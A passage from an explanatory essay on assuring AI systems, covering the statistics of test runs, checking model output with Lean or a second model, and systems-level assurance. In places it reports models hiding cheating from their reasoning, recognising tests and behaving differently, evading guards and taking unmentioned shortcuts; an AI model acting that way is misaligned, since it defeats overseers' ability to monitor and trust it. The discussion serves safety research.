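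The policy may not be enough either. In small experiments described in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, models penalized for mentioning a form of cheating in their final output also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning.

### How much can test runs establish?

If a program fails with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance that it completes *n* runs without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. For 611 runs,

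*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/611) ≈ 0.0049

Running the program 611 times without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that it fails in fewer than about 0.5% of runs.

Menzies and Pecheur list about 611 documented tests of the Remote Agent before launch, fewer than the roughly 3,000 runs Muscettola mentioned. An upper limit on the failure rate calculated from all these tests would be too optimistic, because they were not a random sample of flight conditions. Most ran on simplified set-ups, some at 35 times real speed. Only 22 used the complete flight software, and 12 of those used the spacecraft or its spare hardware. For 22 runs without a failure, the upper limit is about 13%.

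Testers can try to make their runs representative by estimating how often each kind of input will occur in use. Small errors in these estimates need not ruin the result. In an experiment cited by Menzies and Pecheur, researchers deliberately used inaccurate estimates to test a fairly simple program. The errors mattered after a few tests but were negligible after 1,000. Menzies and Pecheur expected more complex systems to need far more tests, possibly too many to run.

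Language models are also difficult to test because they may behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI has found that its models increasingly reason about how they are being assessed, which it calls metagaming. A model could therefore pass thousands of test runs that do not represent how it behaves in use.

For the most critical systems, even perfectly representative tests would take too long. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the reliability such systems need is often higher than anyone can demonstrate. They later recalled, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that requirements of fewer than one failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years) had prompted the paper.

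In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain the problem with a rule of thumb. A system that has run for *t* hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another *t* hours, if there is no other evidence about it. More generally, if every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it will run for *s* more hours is *t* / (*t* + *s*). After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another billion hours is about one in 100,000.

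Engineers can do better than this for conventional software because they have other evidence, such as a proof or a clear account of how the design prevents a failure. They have much less such evidence for a learned model, though this matters less when failures do little harm. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that the confidence required should rise with the consequences of failure and with the degree of automation, since automation makes people less likely to notice a problem and step in. One failure in 200 might be acceptable in a program that drafts letters, but not in one that lands aircraft.

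### An untrusted generator and a trusted checker

Engineers don't need to know how often a model is wrong, or how it finds its answers, if a reliable program can check every answer. In 2026, AI models found proofs of several long-open mathematical conjectures, and the proofs passed checks in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can verify it. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. If a model produces 999 wrong proofs and one right one, Lean rejects the 999 and accepts the right one.

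Lean's kernel verifies the proof, but mathematicians still have to validate the formal statement by reading the definitions and checking that it means what they intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 2 − 3 is 0. A model could therefore prove that *a* − *b* is never negative, which is true of Lean's natural numbers but false in ordinary arithmetic.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, accept that conventional software can check some AI-generated solutions. For other work, such as research or correspondence, it is hard even to specify what counts as correct. Many tasks can be checked only in part. For example, a hospital's software can reject an excessive drug dose but not a wrong diagnosis.

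A self-driving car has the same difficulty. A conventional program can check that a planned route avoids every obstacle on a list, but a learned vision system has to produce the list. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that nobody can assure the accuracy of such a system. If the vision system misses a cyclist, the program may approve a route that hits the cyclist.

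Another AI model might be able to check a learned model's output where conventional software cannot. A telecommunications engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) recommended using separate AI systems to generate code and the guardrails for it, much as companies separate developers from testers. This works better the more the two systems' mistakes differ. If a model gives wrong answers 1% of the time and a checker misses 1% of these at random, one answer in 10,000 is wrong but approved. If the two models share a weakness that causes half of the wrong answers, and the checker misses all of those, the rate rises to about one in 200.

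The system also needs something safe to do when the checker rejects an answer. A mathematician can discard a failed proof and run the model again, but a car whose planned route is rejected at motorway speed needs another safe one at once.

### Should engineers assure the model or the whole system?

In 1988, Rushby used the AALPS loading plans to make a similar case for separate checks. He and Bloomfield extend the idea to whole systems in their 2025 paper, and argue for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". Testing alone cannot justify great confidence in a critical system, so engineers also need to know how it works and how it fails, which they do not know about a learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component, put external checks around it, and add several layers of protection so that no single failure causes an accident.

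This approach lets engineers start from the possible harm. In the cooling plant, they would need strong evidence for the separate shutdown device and much less for a network that advises the operator. The framework by Kapusta and colleagues, written for the US Department of Defense, also covers the whole system within a defined scope. It requires checking to continue after release because the model or its surroundings may change.

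The argument is weaker for a general-purpose model that writes software, answers customers and operates other programs. Its developers cannot list every harmful outcome in advance, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that any external check will probably need more AI. Engineers would then have to assure the checking model, when the external check was meant to spare them from assuring a learned model.

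A capable model might also find a way around its guards. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby gave this possibility little weight because they considered human-level AI remote, but rapid progress since then has made that assumption harder to defend. Engineers need to know what a model can do and what it tends to do before they can decide which guards would contain it. Evaluating the model itself can supply some of this information. One thorough evaluation can also benefit thousands of products that use the same model, including many whose developers could not afford their own.

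Interpretability research could provide the missing account of how a model works. Researchers can already link some patterns of activity inside language models to recognisable concepts, and they can change a model's behaviour by strengthening or suppressing those patterns. This is better evidence than the model's written reasoning because it comes from the calculation that produces the answer. But researchers have identified only part of that calculation, so a model may be deceiving its user even when a pattern associated with deception is inactive. Bloomfield and Rushby call the alignment of opaque models intractable. That fairly describes current assurance for critical uses, but it does not show that research will fail.

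Other researchers study how training produces a model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. In a run like Google's, researchers might use such measurements to find out before release that a penalty was encouraging shortcuts the model didn't mention. They would still need a reliable way to recognise those shortcuts.
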